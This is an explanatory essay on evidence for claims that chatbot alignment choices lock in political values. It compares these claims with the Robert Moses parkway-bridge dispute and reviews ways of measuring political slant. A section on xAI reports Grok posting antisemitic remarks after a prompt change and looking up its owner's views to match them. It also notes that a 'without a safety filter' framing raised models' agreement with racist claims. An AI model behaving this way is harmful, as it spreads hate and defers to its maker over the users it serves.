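# What counts as evidence that an alignment design choice locks in political values

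## What the claim says and what it would take to prove it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Before releasing a model, its developer trains it further, in a process called alignment, to answer questions usefully and refuse some requests. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people have argued over whether alignment also gives the models political values, and whether those values are then hard to remove. Historians have a similar dispute over whether Robert Moses built low bridges across Long Island's parkways to keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from the beaches.

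An early example of the accusation arose when ChatGPT refused to write a poem about Donald Trump's "positive attributes", saying it did not produce partisan content, but then wrote one calling Joe Biden "a leader with a heart so true". *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023), a USA Today report, quoted Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, as saying, "They really made it favor the left perspective". The report said many conservatives suspected staff at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, of secretly controlling its answers.

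A more specific version of the claim is that the company's raters, who grade answers during training, made the chatbot left-wing. The idea has had some support from inside OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that he was most nervous about the bias "of the human feedback raters", according to the newsletter AI in Business.

Someone who says "The raters made the chatbot left-wing" is claiming that the chatbot leans left and that the raters, not the text the model first learned from, caused the lean. The word "made" also suggests, without quite stating, that the raters did this on purpose. People who find the sentence alarming usually also assume that the lean will last.

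### How an assistant is made

Training starts with a base model, which learns only to predict text. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) gives the example of completing "instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model learns grammar, facts and, as OpenAI acknowledges, some biases from billions of such sentences. Post-training is everything after this that shapes how the assistant behaves.

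Post-training usually starts by training the model on examples of good responses. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists this step under its technical name, supervised fine-tuning.

The raters' judgements are used in the next stage, preference training. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The reward model then scores the language model's answers, and training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Preference training is centralized when a company pools many people's judgements into one standard for all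 its users.

Refusal training teaches the model which requests to decline or deflect. OpenAI's instructions to its reviewers in 2023 included "do not complete requests for illegal content" and the broader "avoid taking a position on controversial topics".

Some developers also write a constitution, a statement of principles they use in training. Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* primarily for its model, Claude, to read, and the document applies to the company's general-access models.

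The system prompt comes last. It is a set of instructions that the finished model receives before the user's message, and the developer can change it without retraining the model. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used the system prompt to tell its chatbot Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025).

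Not every model goes through all of this. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists six stages for a fully open model: pre-training, mid-training, an extension to longer texts, demonstrations, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning. Meta's Llama 3.1 had no reinforcement learning at any stage, as Tam points out in *The Neutral Mask* (2026), so RLHF cannot be the source of its politics, whatever they are. Some newer reinforcement learning replaces human judgement with a checkable result, such as whether a piece of code passes its test, so raters cannot have introduced political values at that stage.

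### Four claims in one

Written out in full, the accusation has four parts.

1. The model has a political slant: a systematic difference in how it treats opposed political positions, people or groups.
2. A named design choice caused the slant. A design choice is a decision by the developer that could have gone otherwise, such as who rates answers, what the model refuses or what a constitution says.
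3. Someone chose the design for the sake of that effect. The rival claim is that nobody did, and it needs evidence too.
4. The effect is locked in. It persists because an early choice made change costly, and not because people go on choosing it.

The probabilities of the parts multiply, so someone who is 80% sure of the slant, and 80% sure of each of the three further parts given the ones before it, should be only about 41% sure of the whole claim. Any one part can also be false while the others remain plausible.

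Two poems are too few to establish a political slant, and larger tests have produced conflicting results. In 2023 a paper reported that ChatGPT agreed with Democrats on the great majority of 62 questions, but when AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* put the same questions to GPT-4, it got refusals. Tam argues that earlier findings of a left lean may come from quizzes that force a model to agree or disagree. She gave 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be...", to the base and finished versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model took sides, sometimes left and sometimes right, while the finished assistant laid out several perspectives on every political prompt. If she is right, the lean would still be real for the many users who ask for a yes or a no, but "the chatbot is left-wing" would be too broad a description.

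Reports of a single test can differ. Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) reported the Washington Post's own test of the leading models. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* said that all of them leaned left, while Hindi's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) described ChatGPT as mostly presenting left-leaning arguments and Gemini as offering both sides.

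Even if the slant is real, the raters are only one possible cause. A researcher who had measured ChatGPT's lean told Campus Reform's *Q+A* that the labelers, their instructions, the model's design or its filters could each have contributed, and that nobody outside OpenAI could know. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* reported a pattern that suggests human feedback plays a part: models trained only on the internet tended towards conservative and less educated views, while newer ones refined with feedback tended towards liberal and more educated ones. But newer models differ from older ones in more than their raters. Communications of the ACM described evidence against blaming the raters alone: reward models still scored liberal statements higher after training on data that researchers had curated as benchmarks of objectivity. If that result holds for commercial systems,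 replacing every rater could still leave some of the lean.

The best recent comparison of models before and after post-training concerns countries rather than parties. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave seven pairs of base and finished models short stories of conflict between two countries and asked which side had acted more justifiably. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China, while the finished version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. This is good evidence that post-training as a whole caused the bias, at least for Qwen. It is not evidence that the raters in particular caused it, because the companies disclose too little for Bladon and Bent to separate the effects of demonstrations from those of preference training or safety training. It is also not settled that bias in general arises so late. *Deep and shallow biases in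 language models* (2026) attributes a large share of the bias it measured to pre-training and demonstrations together, with later stages adding more.

Accusers and companies tend to address different questions about intention. A 2023 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *Large language model alignment "bias" and cultural consensus theory*, said that OpenAI had "either implicitly or explicitly" chosen the outlook of a West-coast American liberal. An explicit choice is a decision about politics, whereas an implicit one may mean only that nobody asked who the raters were. OpenAI answered the same year that its guidelines told reviewers not to favour any political group, and that any biases which emerged anyway were "bugs, not features". The guidelines are evidence of what the company told its reviewers, but they don't rule out another motive or show whether the reviewers complied.

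Lock-in is the part of the claim that accusers most often assume. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that, apart from Grok, they had not changed much as power shifted in Washington. That persistence is consistent with lock-in, but equally consistent with developers who could change the models next week and see no reason to. Grok's change of system prompt shows that a few new lines can alter some behaviour at once. Other slants are harder to remove. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, its preference for China shrank by 56% on one form of the question and 36% on the other, but did not disappear. Modest retraining may still remove a slant that outlasts a prompt, so even this result doesn't show how hard the slant would be to remove.

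### What counts as political

The plainest sense of "political values" is party position. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a study that gave chatbots a candidate test from the 2022 Danish general election, of the kind voters use to find a politician who shares their views. All of the chatbots landed at the centre or to the left of it. The measure is clear, but what counts as left depends on the country. The post on Gelman's blog observes that a West-coast liberal, who is on the left in America, is fairly conservative by European standards.

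Contested moral questions also count, even when they don't mention a party. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reported on a study that asked models about topics including the death penalty, transgender rights and school vouchers. Hall, one of the researchers, said people may agree on the basic facts about the death penalty and still differ over which values matter most. One of Alibaba's models answered that the death penalty should be abolished because it gives people no second chance. That answer takes a side, even though many people agree with it.

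The remaining sense concerns who holds authority over the model, which a party quiz would not measure. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, notes that Anthropic's constitution ranks priorities and sets hard constraints. He also reads it as giving the company's own interests general precedence over those of users and other operators. A model could give balanced answers to every election question and still put its maker's interests ahead of its users'. That would fit the definition of a slant because it treats groups whose interests can conflict in systematically different ways.

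### Intended, emergent and alleged effects

A political effect is intended if it occurs and someone chose the design to produce it. It is emergent if the design causes it but nobody chose the design for that purpose. It is alleged if someone claims it but at least one necessary part of the claim lacks evidence.

An "alleged" claim is unproven but may be true. Companies hold most of the evidence that would settle these claims, in rater guidelines, training data and intermediate versions of models, so a true accusation can remain an allegation for years. Semafor's *How ChatGPT inadvertently learned to avoid talking about Trump* included two explanations for the same behaviour. Its headline described the avoidance as accidental, while the conservative commentator Alexander Zubatov thought that "someone has their thumb on the scale". In 2023 an outsider could not have proved either explanation.

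The label also applies to a particular claim rather than to a model. Solid evidence supports the claim that post-training moved Qwen towards China. The claim that Alibaba wanted this is an allegation, and so is the claim that it was an accident. Bladon and Bent say they cannot tell from their data whether the shift was a deliberate target or a side effect of training for something else, such as helpfulness.

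Dividing effects into intended and emergent tends to hide two kinds of case. One is the side effect that a developer foresaw and accepted. In 2023, OpenAI named the make-up of its reviewer pool as a potential source of bias, and it kept using reviewers. By 2026, *Large Language Models* listed unrepresentative labelers as a standard limitation of the method. If a company picks raters for their cost and fluency, knowing that they may tilt the model, the resulting tilt is emergent by definition, because nobody picked them for it. But the company had warning, and most people would hold it more responsible than one that had none.

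The other is an intention that failed, and most of the examples come from xAI. According to internal documents in Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, the company told its raters to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", which is about as direct as evidence of purpose can be. Yet in the study that Stanford reported, both Republicans and Democrats perceived xAI's models as having the second-strongest left-leaning slant of all those tested. xAI did not achieve the effect it intended, so this is evidence only of an attempt.

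Attempts can also have unintended results. After xAI told Grok in July 2025 to "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims, the chatbot posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler, as Czopek recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). That month, users also caught Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own, which looked like the result of an instruction from xAI's leadership. In a statement quoted on Willison's blog (2025), xAI said the model had worked out who made it and searched for the company's views to match them. The company then changed the prompt. If that explanation is right, the behaviour was emergent rather than intended.

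Whether someone intended a political slant matters for blame, and sometimes for law. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), a US executive order, sets rules for both the output and the intent behind models that federal agencies buy. The models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. On a plain reading, a model with a strong lean that nobody chose would break the first rule but not the second. A user who asks about the death penalty gets the same lean whether or not anyone intended it. An unintended lean may even last longer, because the developer has no decision to reverse and may not be looking for a slant.

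## The dispute over Robert Moses's parkway bridges

Robert Moses (1888–1981) never held elected office, but for about forty years he ran much of New York's public building, including highways, housing, playgrounds and beaches. In the 1920s he chaired the Long Island State Park Commission and created Jones Beach State Park on the island's Atlantic shore. He built parkways, which are landscaped roads for pleasure driving, to bring motorists there from the city. The first section of the Southern State Parkway opened in 1927, and the beach opened in 1929. Local roads cross the parkway on bridges so low that trucks and buses still occasionally hit them.

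Everyone in the dispute agrees that the bridges are low. They disagree about why Moses built them that way and whether their height kept anyone off the beach. The same questions of intention and cause arise about a chatbot's politics. Historians have argued about the bridges for decades, even though these questions should be easier to answer for a bridge, which anyone can measure, than for a chatbot.

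### Caro's two witnesses

The accusation comes from *The Power Broker* (1974), Robert Caro's biography of Moses. Caro wrote that Moses wanted to limit poor and lower-middle-class families' use of state parks, and that he told one of his engineers, Sidney Shapiro, to build the parkway bridges too low for buses. The bridges were one of several barriers. Moses had already vetoed a branch of the Long Island Rail Road to Jones Beach. Buses also needed permits to enter state parks, and Black groups found these very hard to get.

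In the passage that NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* reproduces, Caro wrote that buses to the beach had to take local roads, which made the trips "discouragingly long and arduous". He did not claim that buses had no way to get there.

Shapiro was in a position to know, because he was close to Moses and became chief engineer and general manager of the park commission. He gave Caro a hundred hours of interviews on condition that Caro use nothing until Shapiro died, which he did in 1972. But nobody else reported the order. In 2021 Glenn Kessler, the Washington Post's fact-checker, found that Caro's endnotes named only Shapiro as a source for it, according to the extracts in Outside the Beltway's *Robert Moses Bridge Story Debunked*. Caro had more support for his claims about Moses's prejudice and the bus permits. Paul Kern, who had worked at City Hall, agreed with Shapiro that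 Moses considered Black people "dirty", and Kern and another city lawyer described the permits.

His other witness, the regional planner Lee Koppelman, knew of no order and inferred Moses's motive from the height of one bridge. Almost half a century after Moses began building the parkways, Koppelman told Caro that he had been driving along one when he noticed how low the bridges were. He bought a yardstick, measured a bridge at the curb and got eleven feet, where he had expected fourteen. *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) quotes him as saying that he knew "right then what the old son of a gun had done". He didn't measure the other bridges, because he was sure what he would find.

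### Winner's political artifacts

Most people who know the story got it, directly or indirectly, from the political theorist Langdon Winner. In 1980, *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* used the bridges as its main example of someone deliberately building a political purpose into a physical object. James Sumner (2015), who teaches the history of technology, pointed out on a mailing list that the essay has only three paragraphs about the bridges, all of which come from Caro. Winner brought the story to a much larger audience but added no evidence for it.

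Winner's other examples get less attention, though one of them makes a better case for deliberate design. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick's company was fighting a union of skilled iron molders when it installed pneumatic molding machines that unskilled workers could run in its Chicago reaper factory. By his account, the machines made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process, and the company abandoned them after three years, by which time it had broken the union. A road builder may put up low bridges just to save money, but a manufacturer that pays more for worse parts probably isn't after efficiency.

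Winner thought that technologies could have political effects nobody intended. In the late 1940s, researchers at the University of California who wanted a machine to pick tomatoes began developing a mechanical harvester. It made harvesting cheaper, but it suited only large farms that could afford it. Winner reports that the number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and that an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the late 1970s. He also mentions buildings, buses and pavements that disabled people cannot use, and attributes these barriers mostly to long neglect.

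Winner argues that the most important cases "transcend the simple categories" of intended and unintended, because the technology was biased "long in advance" in favour of certain interests. The harvester's effects were emergent, since nobody chose the design in order to ruin small farms, but that does not make them accidental. If the people who pay for research mostly want similar things from it, the results will tend to suit them, even if nobody wishes the losers harm.

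Winner had a separate category for inherently political technologies. These require a particular arrangement of power, or at least fit it much better than the alternatives, whatever the designer wants. He argued that nuclear power needs a central government capable of authoritarian policing. No change to the shape of a reactor would fix that, whereas a few more feet of clearance would have let buses under Moses's bridges. Most accusations against AI companies resemble the bridge story in this respect, because they concern design choices, such as who rates a model's answers. (Winner also thought that such choices tend to become fixed once people have made them.)

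### Joerges's objections

Bernward Joerges, a German sociologist, replied to Winner in 1999. His most damaging point was that American parkways excluded trucks, buses and other commercial vehicles anyway. The custom went back to the nineteenth century, when park drives excluded heavy wagons. Joerges knew of only one exception, the parkway from Washington to Mount Vernon, which admitted buses after a long argument. If the law kept buses off the Southern State, higher bridges would not have let them use it.

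Newspapers of the time support him. According to City Journal, the Herald Tribune told motorists in 1924 that the Bronx River Parkway, which runs north from the city into Westchester County, had "only cars allowed". Moses modeled his parkways on Westchester's and kept their ban on other vehicles. In 1946 he refused to let a company run airport buses along his Belt Parkway in Brooklyn and Queens, and that year his staff were also turning army and navy trucks away from the parkways. City Journal concludes that he simply disliked large vehicles. Turning away army trucks suggests that he enforced the ban against everyone. But letters from 1946 are weak evidence of why he chose a bridge height in the 1920s, and he could have disliked buses for more than one reason.

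The ban also doesn't disprove Shapiro's story, because a legislature can repeal a ban quickly. If Moses wanted to keep buses off the parkways permanently, he might well have wanted low bridges too.

Joerges argued next that people had other ways to reach the shore. The railway had run since 1877, and ordinary roads ran alongside and across the parkways. This refutes any claim that the parkways were the only route, but Caro had already said that the buses took local roads. To refute Caro, Joerges would have had to show that the slower journey deterred few people.

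Joerges had some evidence that things other than the bridges kept people away from Jones Beach. In a 1951 report to the mayor, Moses complained that an 80-cent one-way fare was driving low-income families to an already overcrowded Coney Island. Joerges added that few poor Black people seemed to visit Jones Beach even in the 1990s, when many more of them had cars and no politician was trying to keep them out. He admitted that this rested on "possibly impressionistic" reports from his correspondents.

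Joerges offered two innocent explanations for the height itself. American engineers had written to him that raising the bridges would have cost a great deal, only to make room for vehicles that could not use the road. He also thought appearance mattered, because Moses took care to fit each bridge to its surroundings. Both explanations are plausible. But Joerges doesn't say that any of these engineers had worked on the bridges, so they were probably reasoning from general knowledge of their trade, much as Koppelman had.

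He was not trying to clear Moses's name. In the same article, he calls Moses a "structural racist" and an "undemocratic scoundrel", and acknowledges that Moses had done worse things than build low bridges.

### Woolgar and Cooper's doubts

Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper answered Joerges in the same issue of *Social Studies of Science*. They had a timetable for buses to Jones Beach, and Berry (2015) recalled on the mailing list that they had talked with the editor about printing it alone as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published". They instead printed it at the end of *Do artefacts have ambivalence?* (Woolgar and Cooper, 1999), where they argued that nobody could refute the story.

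They compared the story to an urban legend, which keeps changing and survives debunking. They argued that siding with Joerges would imply that somebody had "definitively established Moses' true intentions". They thought the bridges' effects were no easier to establish. Woolgar had already complained in 1991 that people who tell such stories present one effect of a technology as a plain fact, when different observers would describe its effects differently.

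The timetable shows that buses could reach the beach, but Caro never denied this. He described buses taking local roads. A second article in City Journal cites a similar schedule from the summer of 1937, with several daily routes to the beach from Flushing, in Queens. Neither schedule shows how many people the longer journey discouraged.

Woolgar and Cooper have a point about motive. Shapiro died before the book came out, and one man's memory of an instruction may never be enough for certainty. Some other parts of the story are less uncertain, because people can look up whether parkways banned buses and can measure a bridge. Such checks have already ruled out some versions of the story. Sumner says that readers split over Woolgar and Cooper's article. Some thought the two had abandoned the researcher's duty to answer the question or keep quiet, while others welcomed the reminder that conclusive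 evidence is rare.

In his rejoinder, *Scams Cannot be Busted*, Joerges (1999) put less weight on the history. He wrote that Moses's intentions played no significant role in his argument. He had wanted to warn against careless use of parables in teaching, and he doubted Winner's theory about any technical object, not only these bridges. He added that his own version could also be told differently, and that he had "chosen with care revisionist historical sources". That admission makes his original article less reliable as history, because he had picked sources that suited him. Newspapers from the 1920s independently confirm the bus ban, so that claim still holds.

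### Campanella's measurements

Joerges had also written that Moses did "nothing different on Long Island from any parks commissioner in the country". He meant the ban on buses, but one can also ask whether the height of Moses's bridges was different. In 2017 Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University, compared the 20 original bridges and overpasses on the Southern State with 20 on other parkways of roughly the same period. These included the Saw Mill River and Hutchinson River parkways in Westchester, which make a good comparison because Moses was copying Westchester's roads.

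Moses's bridges on the Southern State had the lowest average clearance of the parkways compared. NYC Urbanism reports that eastbound clearances there averaged 107.6 inches (2.73 metres), and four bridges were under 8 feet. The Saw Mill had the highest average, at 123.2 inches (3.13 metres). Campanella had long doubted the story, but he now concluded that "Sid Shapiro was right".

His figures show that Moses was not just following custom. They also make it more likely that Shapiro told the truth, because his story predicts low bridges. But a tight budget would also lead to low bridges, and so might a preference for a certain look. A defender of Moses who attributes the low bridges to cost has to explain why Westchester spent more.

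The measurements also weaken Koppelman's evidence. The bridge that convinced him was eleven feet (132 inches) high, which is more than the average on any parkway in Campanella's comparison. If he measured correctly, he took an unusually tall parkway bridge as proof of a plot. He made this mistake because he compared it with fourteen feet, and parkway bridges of the period were not built that high.

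The argument reached a wider public in 2021, when Pete Buttigieg, then the US transportation secretary, told the bridge story as an example of racism in infrastructure. Peter Shulman, a historian at Case Western Reserve University, wrote to the Washington Post that historians had largely debunked it, and Kessler looked into it. Kenneth Jackson, a historian of New York at Columbia University, told him, "Caro is wrong". Jackson said that Arnold Vollmer, the landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design, had said cost determined their height. Each side therefore has one insider, whose account is reported by a historian or biographer. Kessler decided that the question "cannot be easily resolved" and advised Buttigieg to stick to what no historian disputes.

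### Would a bus have fitted?

Shulman also wrote to Kessler that he doubted the differences Campanella reported would have mattered in practice. He said buses today are about 118 inches tall, but he didn't know how tall they were in the 1920s.

Winner put the height of buses at twelve feet, or 144 inches, but at least some were far lower. The Fageol Safety Coach, which went on sale in 1921, carried 22 passengers and stood just 76 inches high, according to Fountainhead Museum's *A Fageol Safety Coach is Rescued* (2014). It was unusually low for its time because most earlier buses sat on truck chassis. The Flxible Clipper, a 25-seat long-distance coach of 1938, was 8 feet 2 inches (98 inches) high with a normal load, according to Commercial Motor's *Design Tendencies in an American Long-distance Coach*. The table compares each height with the lowest and highest parkway averages.

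| Bus | Height | Southern State average (107.6 in) | Saw Mill average (123.2 in) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fageol Safety Coach, 1921 | 76 in | fits, 31.6 in to spare | fits, 47.2 in to spare |
| Flxible Clipper, 1938 | 98 in | fits, 9.6 in to spare | fits, 25.2 in to spare |
| Present-day bus (Shulman's estimate) | 118 in | 10.4 in too tall | fits, 5.2 in to spare |
| Winner's bus | 144 in | 36.4 in too tall | 20.8 in too tall |

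Winner's figure of twelve feet for the height of a bus weakens his own argument. A bus that tall wouldn't fit under the average bridge on any parkway Campanella measured, so Moses could have kept it out by building his bridges as high as Westchester's. Bridges on the Southern State average 15.6 inches lower than those on the Saw Mill, but on these averages the difference matters only for a bus between 107.6 and 123.2 inches tall. A present-day bus falls in that range, but neither of the two early ones does.

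But averages can mislead, because a bus has to clear the lowest bridge on its route. The Clipper clears the average Southern State bridge by almost ten inches, but it would have hit the four bridges under 8 feet. That mattered only if at least one of the four stood between the city and the turning for the beach. On the Saw Mill, a 118-inch bus would have only about five inches to spare on average, so it would quite likely meet a bridge it could not pass under. Shulman was sure that the safe clearance was below 118 inches.

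The Fageol bus probably could have driven the whole way. New York now limits its parkways to vehicles under 7 feet 10 inches, and the Fageol was 18 inches lower than that. So when Moses planned the Southern State in 1925, companies could already buy a bus that fit under his bridges, and the ban, rather than the bridges, would have kept it off the road.

Settling the matter would require the lowest clearance on the stretch of each parkway that a beach bus would have used, and the heights of the buses that companies ran in the late 1920s. Resurfacing may have raised the roads since then, in which case the original clearances were larger than Campanella's figures. On the mailing list where Berry described the timetable, Thomas Haigh guessed that Caro had been right at first and that buses later got lower. The two early buses are evidence against that guess, but two models are a small sample,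 and taller buses on truck chassis were probably still running.

While the ban on buses held, the height of the bridges did not affect who got to the beach. Even if every bridge on the Southern State had been as high as the Saw Mill's average, buses would still have had to take the local roads.

### How the story changed

Joerges compared the spread of the story to the children's game in which a sentence changes as it is whispered from player to player. His first example was an article by his former student assistant, which included four claims that are not in Winner's essay: that Moses was an architect, that the bridges date from the 1930s, that Winner himself discovered how low they are, and that New Yorkers had no other route to the beach.

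The claim about access grew stronger as people repeated it. Caro wrote that the bridges made bus trips discouragingly long, and Winner that they would "discourage the presence of buses" on the parkways. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) cites evidence that the builders meant to "preclude" buses and so denied people who relied on public transport access to certain public spaces. Alongside Winner, the paper cites Woolgar and Cooper, even though they had argued that nobody could establish either the motive or the effect. According to History News Network's *Fact Check*, the New-York Historical Society tweeted that the bridges had the effect of "barring" people without cars from the parks.

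The account of who was on the bus also changed. Caro introduced the bridges as a measure against poor and lower-middle-class families, and then described the permits as a further measure against Black visitors. In Buttigieg's version the bus carried "mostly Black and Puerto Rican kids". But in 1930 fewer than 5% of the city's residents were Black and very few were Latino, as City Journal points out, so most of the people whom low bridges could have kept out were working-class and white. The bridges therefore fit a story about class at least as well as one about race, though Moses may still have had racial motives. Campanella made a similar point about American highways in general, telling Newsday in *Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism* that many have racism built into them but "more accurately" classism.

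In the same article, Newsday misreported Campanella's comparison of bridges as a comparison of "20 New York parkways". Sceptics also simplify. Kessler had reached no verdict, and History News Network's headline reflected his uncertainty, but Outside the Beltway called the story "debunked" in its headline.

Winner himself later misplaced the bridges. In a new preface to *The whale and the reactor*, Winner (2020) put them over the Long Island Expressway, a different road that Moses built for general traffic. He also called Koppelman an associate of Moses who "recalled" the purpose of the design. This made Koppelman, a planner who had measured the bridges, sound like an insider who remembered why they were designed that way.

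Joerges predicted in his rejoinder that people would cite the story less. They went on citing it, and so many citations can make the evidence look stronger than it is. By 1998 a journal index listed 151 citations of Winner's essay and the book that reprinted it. Any that repeat the bridge story depend on Caro, and on Shapiro for the order itself.

### Lessons for claims about AI

Anyone judging a claim about a chatbot should therefore start by finding its original source. Ten articles about a model's left-wing bias may all describe the same test, and they may disagree about what it found, as reports of the Washington Post's test did. The test's questions and answers are better evidence than any summary.

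A measurement also needs the right comparison. Koppelman compared a parkway bridge with a height that wasn't used on parkways, while Campanella compared it with other parkway bridges. If Claude leans left, that is weak evidence about the effect of Anthropic's constitution unless Claude leans further left than similar models trained without one.

Moses's bridges were lower than Westchester's, but the difference may have had no effect, because the ban would have kept buses off the parkways either way. Similarly, anyone who attributes a model's slant to a refusal policy has to check how the model would have responded without the policy. If the base model already leaned that way, the policy may also have been redundant.

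Motive needs its own evidence, because a design can fail to have its intended effect or have an effect nobody intended. Moses may well have given the order that Shapiro remembered, yet the bridges may have kept nobody off the parkway whom the ban didn't already exclude. xAI's instructions to its raters about "woke ideology" likewise did not fully achieve their aim. By contrast, thousands of people lost their farms and jobs because of the tomato harvester, although nobody had plotted against them.

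## Showing that a model has a political slant

Anyone who wants to explain a chatbot's slant first has to show that it has one. Researchers have four main ways to do this. They give the model a political questionnaire, ask it to write something or play a role, send it matching requests from opposite political sides, or ask people of different parties which way its answers lean. These methods go wrong in different ways, and they can give different results for the same company's models.

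### Questionnaires

The best-known questionnaire is the Political Compass, which has been online since 2001. It presents 62 statements, such as that nobody chooses their country of birth, so "it's foolish to be proud of it". Respondents must choose strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree. The site turns the answers into two scores between −10 and +10, one for economics (left to right) and one for social questions (libertarian to authoritarian).

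The test is easy to run and its scores are easy to compare, but the layout of the questions can produce a political score on its own. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) worked out the site's unpublished scoring rule by submitting 372 random sets of answers. They found that a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 0 on the economic scale but +4.36 on the social scale, which is clearly authoritarian. The economic effects cancel out because agreeing counts as left-wing on nine statements and right-wing on the other nine. The 43 social statements split 31 to 12, so their effects don't cancel out. A model that tends to choose the first option could therefore look authoritarian even if it isn't responding to the content of the statements.

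To separate a model's opinions from any preference for an answer's position or letter, Debevc and colleagues asked the questions in four formats: the original, one with the order of the answers reversed, one with the answer letters reversed, and one with both reversed. Averaging over the four cancels out such preferences. They tested eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. They also varied the instructions, the introductory text and the language (14 in total), and sampled 300 combinations for each setting of each model.

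The larger models still leaned left and libertarian. On economics, 71% of the largest Gemma's preferred answers pointed left, compared with the 50% expected from random answering. So the format alone does not explain the left lean in questionnaire results, at least for these models. The smallest Gemma scored about 50% throughout, which put it near the centre of the compass. Its answers had no detectable connection to what the statements meant, so it would be a mistake to read that position as centrism.

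Wording still affected scores a good deal. Switching the language often changed a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. One introductory text told the models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models wrote a reply before choosing an option, that text raised their agreement with a claim of racial superiority by an average of 1.32 steps on a three-step scale. A half-point gap between two models therefore means little if the researchers worded their questions differently.

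Reordering the options can't fix the problem of forced answers, which Röttger and colleagues raised in 2024. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Röttger's team found models gave substantively different answers when forced to choose from the compass's four options than when free to write their own. Wachter and colleagues let models answer 105 prompts in their own words and counted "prefer not to answer" as a separate result. GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model, both old by now, often avoided taking a side. Wachter and colleagues also argue that adding a middle option such as "maybe" doesn't help much, because nobody can tell whether it means a moderate view or a reluctance to answer.

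The 2026 US midterms showed how much a model's answers can depend on whether it is forced to choose a candidate. Convovo, a research and design studio, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch story. But Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that when 160 people asked for voting advice in their own ChatGPT accounts in the last days of the campaign, it recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers.

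OpenAI objected that Convovo had used a developer interface, which doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. That is a fair objection to claims about what voters are being told, but it doesn't explain the 97%. GPT chose the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, so it wasn't just naming the likely winner. The forced question shows that the model favors Democrats when it has to choose, while the audit of real accounts shows that it rarely makes an open choice for an ordinary user.

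### Free text and role-play

Letting a model write freely avoids forced answers. Researchers led by Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden gave six models 77 kinds of writing task, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 issues such as whether to nationalise schools. They classified about 148,000 texts as for, against or neutral, and compared them with Swedish parties' positions in the 2026 election. The university's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the models usually ended up near the middle, except Grok, which deviated on migration, crime and gender. GPT's texts were mostly neutral, which fits Tam's finding that open prompts draw balanced answers.

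Sorting texts into three classes is crude, though, because an article that takes no position would be labeled "neutral" even if it gave one side the better arguments.

Role-play puts more pressure on a model to take a side than direct questions do. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) ran eight models through 20 scenarios. In one, the model's city becomes a "Sanctuary City", which limits its cooperation with immigration enforcement. A friend says, "We must protect our neighbors", and the model has to say what it thinks and feels. Each scenario then has three more stages, in which the model weighs conflicting loyalties, states what it won't compromise on before a deadline, and explains what it sacrificed. The models took stronger stances in the role-play, averaging 4.47 on a scale from 0 (no stance) to 5 (a strong stance and a commitment to act), compared with 3.08 for direct questions.

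Khetan and Khetan used three AI judges, versions of Grok, GPT and Claude, to mark every answer from 0 to 20 on ten traits. They counted five traits as liberal, such as egalitarianism, and five as conservative, such as deference to authority. A weighted sum of the marks gives a score from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven of the eight models leaned left, with averages between 25 and 39, and the eighth, Grok 4.1, averaged −7.8.

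The evidence that Grok leans right is weaker than it appears. Its scores varied so much between scenarios that, if its true average were zero, chance alone would produce a result at least this far from zero about 27% of the time. The paper also gives more than one score for some models, including −17.8 and −22.7 for Grok. Gemini scores 28.4 in one table and 14.2 in another.

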